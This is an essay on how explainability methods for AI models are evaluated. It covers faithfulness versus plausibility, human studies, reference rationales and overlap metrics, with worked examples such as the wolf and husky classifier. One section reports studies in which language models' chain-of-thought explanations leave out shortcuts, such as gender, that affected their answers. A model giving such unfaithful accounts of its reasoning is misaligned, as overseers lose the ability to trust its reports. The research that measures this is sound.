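# Human judgement in the evaluation of explainability methods

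## What does an explainability method produce, and what can be right or wrong with it?

An explainability method is a procedure that takes an AI model, and often one input to it, and returns an account of the model's behaviour. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. It usually studies neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why the network labelled a certain photo "wolf".

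A developer may want such an account to find the cause of an error, and a doctor may want one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medical evidence. Sometimes the law requires one. US lenders that refuse an application must send the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. But an account can be false, or true but unhelpful, so the methods need testing. Whether people should do the judging depends on what is being tested.

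### The wolf and husky classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photos by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Its inputs came from an early layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on other photos. On 60 further photos, it output "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" everywhere else, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

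The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. The classifier labelled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same ten photos with explanations, only 3 said they would trust it, and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample is small, and no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look, though probably not all of it.

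### Kinds of explanation

What the students saw was a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Drawn over an image, the scores form a saliency map. The method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, LIME, gets its scores by trial. It cuts the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of patches, runs the classifier on each altered copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the classifier's output from the list of patches still visible. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME returns

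$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ mimics $f$ on copies weighted by their closeness $\pi_x$ to the photo $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated candidates. For the husky in the snow, the patches that push the output towards "wolf" are patches of snow. Other attribution methods skip the trials and compute a gradient: how much the "wolf" score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter.

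A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the output would be different. Here it could be the same husky standing on grass, with the output "husky". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as finding minimal and meaningful changes. The format suits the way people ask for reasons. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), someone who asks why a thing happened usually has an alternative in mind, so "why wolf?" usually means "why wolf rather than husky?"

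Concept-based explanations score ideas that people already have words for. A user collects some photos with snow and some without it. The method finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, then measures whether a small step in that direction raises the "wolf" score. The result might be a high score for "snow" and a score near zero for "pointed ears".

Some methods describe part of the network instead of a single decision. For example, a method might describe a neuron, a unit that computes one number, with a phrase such as "responds to white ground" or with an artificial image that makes the number as high as possible.

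Lastly, a language model can write out a reason for its own answer, such as "long muzzle, yellow eyes, therefore a wolf". Researchers call this a self-explanation, or usually chain-of-thought when the model writes the reasoning before the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that the same process generates both the answer and the explanation, without separate access to information about how the model reached its answer. The stated reason can still be true, but the process doesn't guarantee that it is.

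### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

One saliency map of the husky that the classifier labelled "wolf" might highlight the snow, and another might highlight the muzzle and ears. A viewer who knows about dogs but not about this classifier would probably prefer the second map, since that is where a person would look. That map is wrong, because the classifier relied on the snow.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The snow map is faithful and the muzzle map is plausible. Usefulness is a separate quality, measured by how much an explanation improves what a person can do compared with having no explanation. The snow map is useful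 to someone deciding whether to deploy the classifier.

A faithful explanation of a bad classifier shows the classifier's bad reasons, so the explanation itself can look bad. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments in a controlled setting where, as in the snow example, a model could succeed through a shortcut. Some training techniques made explanations more plausible and, less consistently, more faithful, so faithfulness could not be inferred from plausibility. Another technique made the model more robust when the shortcut stopped working, but made its explanations less faithful.

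A complete description of a model is a perfectly faithful explanation of it, but an unreadable one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that often nothing less can be completely faithful. For the wolf classifier, the complete description would be a long list of weights on unnamed features. A gradient map has a milder form of this problem. It gives the exact rate at which the score responds to each pixel, yet Mucsányi and colleagues find such maps noisy and hard to interpret beyond a rough region of interest. Outside the laboratory, *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were algorithmically correct. One user wanted concrete examples instead of theory, and others wanted explanations tied to their own care context.

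Explanations that are convincing but false are harder to spot. Some come from methods whose output barely depends on the model. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, showed the crisp outline of a bird throughout. The method was working more or less as an edge detector. Such a method would outline the husky neatly whatever the classifier had learned.

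Self-explanations can fail by leaving out a shortcut that affected the model's answers. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) tested models that take both images and text on two tasks with a built-in shortcut. In one, similar to the wolf case, the models had to tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually gives the answer away. In the other, they had to judge whether a celebrity's hair was blond, and gender is the shortcut because most of the blond celebrities are women. The study compared accuracy on photos where the shortcut helps with accuracy on photos where it misleads, and examined the written reasoning where the gap was significant. In the bird task, every model's reasoning cited the background at a substantial rate. In the hair task, many of the texts mentioned gender, but none gave it as a reason.

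The researchers guess that a cue appears in the text when relying on it sounds reasonable. The accuracy gap applies to sets of photos, so it does not prove any single text false, and another language model sorted the texts. But if gender affects the answers overall, some of those texts leave out a real cause.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing explanations of individual answers by erasing one object from a photo and running the model again. Across eight open models, explanations sometimes omitted the object even when removing it shifted the answer probabilities a lot, and sometimes mentioned it when the shift was small. Image editing can leave traces that affect a model, so the researchers also ran photos through the editor without removing anything, and this produced smaller shifts.

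Self-explanations can still carry information about a model, even when they leave out something unflattering. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its self-explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

An explanation can also be faithful and easy to read but help no one. Suppose a ranger has to find the huskies in a batch of wolf and husky photos, all taken in snow. The classifier outputs "wolf" for every photo, and every map highlights the snow. The maps are faithful and quick to read, but they are the same for both animals, so they don't help the ranger sort the photos. The developer who planted the snow learns nothing from them either. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but a faithful one may still be too technical or too far from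 the user's task to support a decision. Mucsányi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not yet seen explanations used successfully to debug models.

A false explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better, so they accept right answers more often and perform better. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, but it helps users because it is a disguised signal of whether the answer is correct.

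### Two links, and what can test them

For a person to understand a model through an explanation, the explanation must reflect the model, and the person must learn something true from the explanation.

The wolf classifier shows how a person can draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation that is faithful and readable. A saliency map shows which region mattered, but not which property of that region. A light background at the bottom of the picture was enough for the classifier to output "wolf", but a student who sees the snow highlighted will naturally conclude that it detects snow. That student would expect the classifier to label a husky on a pale beach "husky", when it would probably output "wolf".

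People can test a classifier by labelling photos and counting how often it agrees with their labels, but this doesn't work for testing the link between an explanation and the model. The right answer is then a fact about the inside of the model, which people do not know. If they did, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, they would not need the explanation. People asked to mark the part of the photo that matters will mark the animal, which ought to decide the classification but is the wrong answer for this classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness tests to exclude human judgement of an explanation's quality altogether, because such judgement measures plausibility.

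There may not even be a single correct answer to compare an explanation with. An attribution method has to divide one output among many parts of the input. If the "wolf" score is 0.9 and the photo has two regions, snow and animal, infinitely many pairs of scores add up to 0.9. Wang and colleagues make this point in general and note that designers add further rules to narrow the choice, for instance that a feature with no effect on the output gets a score of zero. That rule leaves only one possible pair for the snow classifier, because the animal has no effect and the snow gets the full 0.9, but it doesn't narrow the choice for a network in which the ears count only when there is snow, because both regions affect the output.

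Methods fill the gap with assumptions, such as what to replace the snow with when testing its effect (grey, grass or an average photo). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method involves such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

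The tests disagree as well. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score on the full input and $R$ for the parts that an explanation selects. Two common measures are

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R)$$

An explanation does well on sufficiency (a low score) if the selected parts alone are enough to keep the output, and on comprehensiveness (a high score) if removing them weakens the output. If there is snow on both sides of the husky, and either side is enough for "wolf", an explanation that selects only the left side does well on sufficiency because that side alone keeps the output. It does badly on comprehensiveness because the right side still keeps the output when the left is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third based on small changes to the input, can each rank the same pair of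 explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that "faithful" is an incompletely specified requirement, and that whoever runs the test has to justify the missing choices by reference to the setting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes much the same situation for explanations in words, where nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

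Explanations can still be tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states that a check must at least be able to refute the explanation. Pasting grass over the snow and rerunning the classifier is such a check. A person may do the pasting, but the result depends on the classifier's output, not on the person's opinion of the map. When researchers plant the cause themselves, as with the hand-picked photos, they also have a reference explanation to compare against. Even then, faithfulness is a matter of degree because an explanation simpler than the model loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore suggest that researchers ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

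The link between explanation and person needs a different kind of test, because it concerns a change in someone's beliefs. A program can count the highlighted patches or the words in a text, but it cannot determine from the explanation alone whether a reader came away with a true idea. That also depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a machine learning practitioner may be able to read a small network of probabilities where a layperson needs a handful of weighted features, and Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a doctor may see through a medical explanation that convinces everyone else. So the evidence has to come from what people can do with the explanation that they could not do without it, whether in a simplified exercise or in their real work. The 27 students gave some evidence of this sort when they wrote down how they thought the classifier told the animals apart. The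 researchers could mark those answers right or wrong because they had chosen snow as the cue themselves.

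## When should people be brought into an evaluation?

Disputes about human studies mostly concern the last steps of an evaluation, when participants rate explanations or work with them. By then people have already made several choices that affect the outcome. In spring 2025, researchers from AI and from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to write experiment designs that others could reuse. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, lists the difficulties the group set out to address: how to weigh technical rigour against human needs when choosing what to measure, how to measure it consistently, and how to fit both to a particular use. The designs are sketches without results, but they are detailed enough to show which steps involve people.

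### Where people take part

One of the designs concerns a classifier that sorts medical images into five tumour types but has trouble distinguishing type 2 from type 3. Somebody first has to choose the purpose of the explanations, which here is to help medical experts correct the classifier. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) uses counterfactual explanations to show that another purpose could require a different explanation. An explanation meant to tell a rejected applicant what to do next should leave out age, because the applicant can't change it, but one meant to help the applicant contest the decision may need to mention it.

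People also prepare the data. Medical experts check the labels on the tumour images, and in some studies they mark the region that should determine the label. Someone then selects the cases. The Dagstuhl group suggests showing participants 20 images, 3 of which the classifier gets wrong. Participants need some mistakes to correct, but too many would soon make them lose trust in the classifier, which would affect the other measurements.

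In this design, participants use the explanations instead of rating them for qualities such as clarity. Experts correct the classifier's labels, some with explanations and some without. The researchers then retrain the classifier on the corrections and test it on held-out images. The group without explanations is essential because experts would probably improve the classifier even without them.

Someone, such as a hospital or an auditor, must still decide whether the improvement is large enough to matter, and there may be reasons to say no that the experiment did not measure. Freiesleben and König would reject even a successful explanation if it serves a morally questionable purpose.

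### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

The usual terms for types of evaluation come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which classifies evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is. A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants. For the wolf classifier, a program could grey out the highlighted patches and record how far the "wolf" score falls. In a human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as predicting the classifier's output from a map. An application-grounded evaluation tests the explanations in real work. For example, biologists who survey wolves with automatic cameras might use the maps to find mislabelled photos.

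If a researcher has a concrete application in mind, such as helping doctors diagnose a certain disease, Doshi-Velez and Kim consider application-grounded evaluation the best choice, because it directly tests whether the system serves its purpose. They want researchers to compare how much the system's explanations and human-written ones help people do the task. Such studies are slow and expensive. When the intended users are hard to recruit, lay people can do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.

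Simpler tasks also suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. A researcher studying this needs to control how hard the task is, which a real job seldom allows. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

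Doshi-Velez and Kim find evaluation without participants most appropriate for kinds of model that researchers have already tested with people. For example, if experiments have shown that people understand short decision trees, a researcher can count branches to show that a new tree is shorter. They also allow it when a method is too immature to show to anyone, or when an experiment on people would be unethical. Their general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim, so a researcher who claims that a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least on a closely related task.

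Whether a simplified task resembles the real one is itself an empirical question. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table in which $M_{ij}$ records how well people do real task $i$ with method $j$. Standard techniques could then look for short lists of numbers $u_i$ and $v_j$, describing the tasks and the methods, such that

$$M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$$

Tasks with similar numbers would have similar needs, and researchers could use the numbers to predict which methods suit a new task. But every entry in the table requires an experiment in a real application. Without the table, a researcher who picks a simplified task is making an educated guess.

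Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, try to design better evaluations by starting from what users need. Someone who takes advice from an AI system needs to know when the advice is likely to be wrong. Forward simulation, in which participants predict the system's output, does not test this, because a participant can correctly predict a wrong output without noticing that it is wrong. Liao and colleagues suggest a task in which people judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

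They also asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate the importance of 12 qualities of explanations in different situations. Faithfulness came first overall, but the order depended on the situation. Among experts, completeness (whether the explanation covers everything the AI uses) came third for auditing a model and last for supporting a decision. For a first assessment of what an AI system can do, the two groups together rated ease of understanding above faithfulness. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications, such as medical diagnosis and hiring. All the ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and the online workers considered only personal investment. They are a reasonable guide to what a study should measure but don't show that explanations with the preferred qualities would help anyone.

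### The case for evidence from people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) take the strictest position in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, arguing that anyone who claims a method makes AI explainable to people needs evidence from people. They compare an explanation to a signal, which can be sent without being received or understood correctly. They reject the frequent reply that short or plain-language explanations are obviously clear, because even a brief text in one's own language can be confusing, and experts who help design a method can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand it. They make an exception for some scientific work, where explanations lead to a principle that experts can check directly.

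Their main analogy is with medicine, where no company would sell a drug on the strength of biological theory and mouse trials alone. The analogy is good, but it supports something narrower than a general demand for human studies. A drug trial compares patients who got the drug with patients who did not, so its equivalent is a test of what people can do with and without the explanation. Many of the studies that Suh and colleagues read instead asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, which is closer to asking patients whether the pill looks effective. The analogy also suggests that tests without people should come first, as mouse trials do in medicine.

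### The case for defining correctness first

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that human judgement is not enough to validate an explanation, whether experts mark the right answer in advance or assess the explanation afterwards. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a pattern nobody knows about yet. An incorrect explanation can also give people a false sense of understanding.

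Their central example is the suppressor variable, an input that carries no information about the answer but helps the model clean up another input. Suppose that a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to remove that part of the reading. In the simplest mathematical version, the answer $y$ is independent of an input $x_2$, and the model's other input is

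$$x_1 = y - x_2$$

The model can recover $y$ exactly by adding $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the best model gives both the same weight. Many popular attribution methods, including LIME, give suppressors like $x_2$ a score above zero. A doctor who sees a high score for age might wrongly dismiss the explanation, knowing that age has nothing to do with the disease, or wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease. The common automatic tests don't catch the problem either, because deleting $x_2$ makes the predictions worse, and so the high score counts as faithful.

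Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to define formally what a correct explanation would be, for each use, before they design a method. The researchers would then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data constructed so that the right answer is known. People are needed in the first two steps. The first is to find out what users and other stakeholders need to know, through interviews, questionnaires or panels. The second is to turn those needs into a formal definition. Nobody can prove that the definition captures what the stakeholders meant, so Haufe and colleagues want teams from several professions to agree on it.

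In the blood pressure example, these first steps determine whether the high score for age is an error. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that the model uses age, but the same score would mislead a doctor looking for causes of the disease. An evaluator can't use mathematics to choose between these two purposes.

Haufe and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI, and take them as a sign that human biases interfere with objective evaluation. That inference is weak, because if an explanation is supposed to help people decide, a study that finds no improvement has still measured the intended outcome. The study may not show why the explanation failed, though, which is a real limitation.

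Suh and colleagues answer the charge of bias by pointing out that researchers test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photos that people labelled, even though it also contains human biases. This answer works for studies of usefulness, because they are about people, including their biases. It doesn't work for faithfulness, because people cannot see why a network labelled a husky a wolf. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) also separate the two. They call human evaluation the gold standard for whether explanations help people, but point out that a person looking at a strange saliency map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed.

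### When a new human study is unnecessary

Freiesleben and König list "Every XAI Paper Needs Human Studies" among the field's misconceptions. In their view, researchers need participants to find out which explanation is good for a particular person, but not to decide what counts as an explanation in the first place. That question needs conceptual and mathematical work, which they argue has to come early because the number of possible explanations is unlimited. Without a theory to narrow the search, researchers may never reach the good ones.

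Their rule is that a method's purpose determines how it should be tested. A method for finding bugs needs a study with developers, while a method that estimates some quantity from the model needs a comparison of speed and accuracy with other estimators. The strict position overlooks this difference because it treats work on explainability as one kind of claim. For example, if a researcher finds a way to compute the same attribution scores ten times faster, users will see the same maps as before, so researchers would learn nothing from a new human study.

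A new method that produces a familiar kind of explanation may not need a new user study. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose testing the parts of a system separately, with computational checks for the algorithm that extracts information from the model and user studies for the way the system presents that information. They compare this to software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally whether the program meets its users' needs. Testing the parts separately makes it easier to find out why an explanation failed. It also saves work, because a new algorithm for counterfactual explanations would need only the computational checks. Earlier studies have already tested such explanations thoroughly with people.

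But Sokol and Vogt also warn that user study results do not necessarily transfer from one use to another. If so, the exemption applies only to the extent that the earlier participants and tasks resemble the new ones. A study in which students understood counterfactual explanations of loan decisions gives little support for showing a new kind to nurses.

One of the Dagstuhl designs, for a study of nurses, shows what the fuller test would involve. A bed has become free in intensive care, and each participant decides which patient gets it, first alone and then after seeing the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking, another also gets counterfactual explanations, and another gets feature attributions. The AI is right in 80% of cases. The researchers would count how often nurses choose the right patient and how often they follow the AI when it is wrong or ignore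 it when it is right.

Researchers agree more about the order of the tests. Stumpf and colleagues want researchers to check that an explanation is technically sound before any user study. The best reason, from Sokol and Vogt, is that an explanation that works well on people but is incorrect can do harm. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collect more practical reasons in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could assess. Usability researchers have also warned that testing a design on users too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one.

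The order is sensible, but researchers can't settle technical soundness with a single pass-or-fail test. Haufe and colleagues note that measures of qualities such as faithfulness rank explainability methods inconsistently, so researchers have to decide which measure matters for their intended use. Before a method exists, researchers can already ask future users what they need to know, because none of these reasons for waiting applies to that step.

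### How often researchers test with people

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research publications. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also contained terms for testing with people. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text. To count, a paper needed "human", "user" or a similar word just before a listed term such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so the phrase "a user study with 40 participants" would not match. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so 128 is a minimum. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would bring the share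 to only 7%, but they give no evidence that the error is at most tenfold. The total also includes any paper with "XAI" in its title or abstract, whether or not its authors claim that people will understand something better.

More troubling, 109 of the 237 relevant papers had no human study, although their titles or abstracts contained the search terms. Some may have matched because "human feedback", one of the search phrases, can refer to training a model. Others compared explanations with human annotations without testing the explanations on anyone.

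Nauta and colleagues read the main text of 312 papers instead of relying on phrases in the abstract. The papers introduced explainability methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, and 22% included a user study. That share stayed near one in five over the years, while other quantitative evaluation became slightly more common. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the field of application, or about 5% of all the papers. For new methods at leading conferences, one in five is a much better estimate than 0.7%, though the data stop in 2020.

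A third of the papers offered only a few examples that looked convincing. The human judgement in such an evaluation comes from the method's own authors, who select the examples and judge them. Among the papers with quantitative tests, agreement with what people already know or believe was one of the two properties measured most often. Participants in Liao and colleagues' surveys ranked it tenth out of twelve.

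For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, five of them research scientists at large technology companies. All nine said that automatic judges and metrics are becoming a popular way to assess explanations and similar texts. Those in industry said they almost always use automatic judges by default for open-ended text, because they need results quickly and can seldom collect human annotations outside long-term research. The academics were more willing to involve people. One professor typically has people annotate a small part of the data and compares their answers with the automatic scores.

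The interviewees did not fully trust the scores. One said the hardest part was making sense of them, and another trusted a score if it agreed with their own judgement. A third said their team usually reads a sample of the outputs, and called this "not very satisfactory". Nine interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and three of the nine interviewees had never evaluated explanations directly. Still, the accounts suggest that where automatic judges are the default, people remain informally involved by picking examples to read and deciding whether to believe a score.

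Hossain and colleagues built a tool to make this informal checking more systematic. It shows how scores are distributed over thousands of explanations and lets users open the unusual ones to see the image and the evidence behind each score. In a test, 16 researchers and practitioners found more possible problems using the tool than using a spreadsheet-style display, although some preferred the simpler display for studying one case closely.

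## Can people supply the correct explanation when the test data are built?

Many automatic scores depend on people because they compare an explanation with a reference explanation that people prepared in advance. Annotators can prepare it by marking the parts of an input that should decide the answer, such as the insult in an abusive comment or the outline of a wolf in a photo. Alternatively, the designers of a test can construct the data, or even the model, so that they know which parts do decide the answer. Both approaches produce a list of words or pixels, and the same formulas work on either list. However, only the designers' list describes the model, since annotators mark what people would use to solve the task.

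### Marked words and outlines

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), the standard collection of marked references for text, puts seven existing datasets into one format. In one, a model must decide whether a film review is positive, in another whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, and in another whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised or lowered some outcome. For each text, people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. For photos, the equivalent is an outline or a rectangle (a bounding box) around the object.

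The evidence annotators mark depends heavily on their instructions. One dataset consists of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For contradictions, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For pairs that do neither, they could mark words only in the second. A method that highlights a word in the first sentence of such a pair is therefore counted as wrong, even if the model used that word. In some other datasets, annotators marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so a method could lose points for highlighting good evidence that nobody had marked. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete marks for parts of the test data to reduce this problem.

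DeYoung and colleagues also measured agreement between annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Average kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the six datasets they checked. This is fairly high, but it measures how well people agree with each other, not with a model. They count a match with human rationales as plausibility and test faithfulness separately, using sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

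Later users have not always kept agreement with people separate from faithfulness to the model. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) adds two measures of agreement to two measures of faithfulness and reports the total as overall performance. A method can therefore make up for a low faithfulness score by highlighting what a person would have highlighted.

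### Scoring the overlap

Let $R$ be the set of parts that an explanation highlights and $G$ the set of parts in the reference. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the parts in both sets by the parts in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|R \cap G|}{|R \cup G|}$$

Precision is the share of the highlighted parts that belong to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the explanation highlights. F1 combines them:

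$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,|R \cap G|}{|R| + |G|}$$

When the parts are tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads, researchers call this token F1. ERASER also has a more lenient score for whole passages, which counts a highlighted passage as correct if its IoU with any marked passage exceeds 0.5. For methods that give every word a graded score, ERASER measures the area under the curve of precision against recall across all possible cut-offs. The pointing game, common for images, uses only the highest-scoring point and measures the share of images in which that point lies inside the reference region.

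Suppose a photo of a wolf in snow consists of 100 patches. Annotators mark the 20 patches that show the wolf, but the classifier's designers know that it uses only 30 patches of snow. One explainability method highlights 30 patches, of which 24 are among those snow patches, 2 are on the wolf and 4 are elsewhere. A second method highlights 20 patches, of which 16 are on the wolf, 3 are among those snow patches and 1 is elsewhere. Each method gives its highest score to a patch in the region it mainly highlights. The IoU between the first method's patches and the annotators' patches is 2 / (30 + 20 − 2), or about 0.04.

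| Reference | Method | IoU | F1 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, marked by annotators | Highlights snow | 0.04 | 0.08 | Miss |
| Wolf, marked by annotators | Highlights wolf | 0.67 | 0.80 | Hit |
| Snow, known to designers | Highlights snow | 0.67 | 0.80 | Hit |
| Snow, known to designers | Highlights wolf | 0.06 | 0.12 | Miss |

The ranking reverses completely. A researcher who used the annotators' reference to choose a method would pick the one that hides the classifier's fault. Trying another overlap score would not help, because F1 equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so IoU and F1 always rank explanations of a single image in the same order.

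Correcting for chance would not help either, because the wolf method would still score far above the snow method. It does fix a different defect, which is why Brandl and Eberle (2024) prefer kappa, a chance-corrected measure, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. A method that highlights the entire photo conveys nothing, yet it gets an F1 of 0.33 against the annotators' 20 patches, while its kappa is 0.

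Marked references are least useful when the model makes a mistake. If the classifier labels a husky "wolf", the annotators' marks show why the animal is a husky, but nobody has marked a reason for answering "wolf". Jacovi and Goldberg object to human-made references partly because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Brandl and Eberle compared models' explanations with human marks only where the model had answered correctly. This makes the comparison meaningful but leaves out the errors, which a developer most needs to understand.

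### Human rationales put to the model's test

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed the usual procedure by treating human rationales as if an explainability method had produced them and checking them against models. They used six text datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a neural language model and the most accurate of the four.

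On five of the six datasets, the words people marked as rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models. If human rationales were the correct explanation of a good model, they should have fit RoBERTa best. Deleting the marked words lowered the probability of RoBERTa's answer by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset, which was more than for the simpler models. But RoBERTa's answers evidently also depended a good deal on words that nobody had marked.

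Individual examples show several causes. In one abusive comment, the annotator marked one personal attack but missed another, so deleting the marked words barely changed the model's output. In another example, annotators correctly marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction between two sentences, but the model had not learned to treat these words as a contradiction. A harmless comment had nothing to mark, and its empty rationale got a sufficiency score of 0.97 out of 1 because the model outputs "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues correct for this last effect by comparing each score with the model's output on an empty input. After the correction, rationales for harmless comments were barely better than an empty input.

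A low score therefore shows that the annotator and the model differ, but not which of them is at fault. That difference is enough to rule out using the marks as the correct explanation of that model.

Brandl and Eberle found something similar in newer language models. They asked four open models, including versions of Llama and Gemma, to classify film reviews and news articles about forced labour and then list the words that supported the answer. The researchers then masked words and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. Masking the words the models had chosen reduced it at least as much as masking the words people had marked, especially within the first tenth of words masked. Yet the models' choices agreed only moderately with people's, with kappa mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews and from 0.12 to 0.48 on the forced labour articles. A benchmark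 based on human marks would have given the models' explanations lower scores because of this disagreement.

### When annotators disagree

What annotators mark as evidence varies with the person and the task. Brandl and Eberle personally recruited and instructed three people, who marked evidence for and against claims about climate change. The annotators' average agreement was a kappa of only 0.36. Some of the claims were vague. For example, "The polar bear population has been growing" doesn't specify a period or place, so reasonable readers can disagree about which sentences are relevant to it.

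Some of the variation may follow social groups. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected 7,458 annotations from 744 people in six groups of equal size, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). Each person labelled about ten texts and marked the words that led them to choose each label. For most earlier datasets, annotators were given the label and asked to justify it, so they were explaining somebody else's decision. The texts were customer reviews, film reviews and common-sense questions, such as where you would find people standing in a line outside. People who agree on the answer "bus depot" may still base it on different words, such as "people standing" or "a line outside".

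To separate disagreement about reasons from disagreement about labels, the researchers kept only the 522 of 1,243 texts on which all six groups chose the same label. They then computed highlights for 16 language models with two attribution methods and compared them with each group's marks. On the reviews, the highlights generally agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity, though among white annotators of film reviews they agreed better with the younger ones. On the common-sense questions, agreement did not differ much between groups. For one attribution method, the average token F1 was 0.29, and the average gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054.

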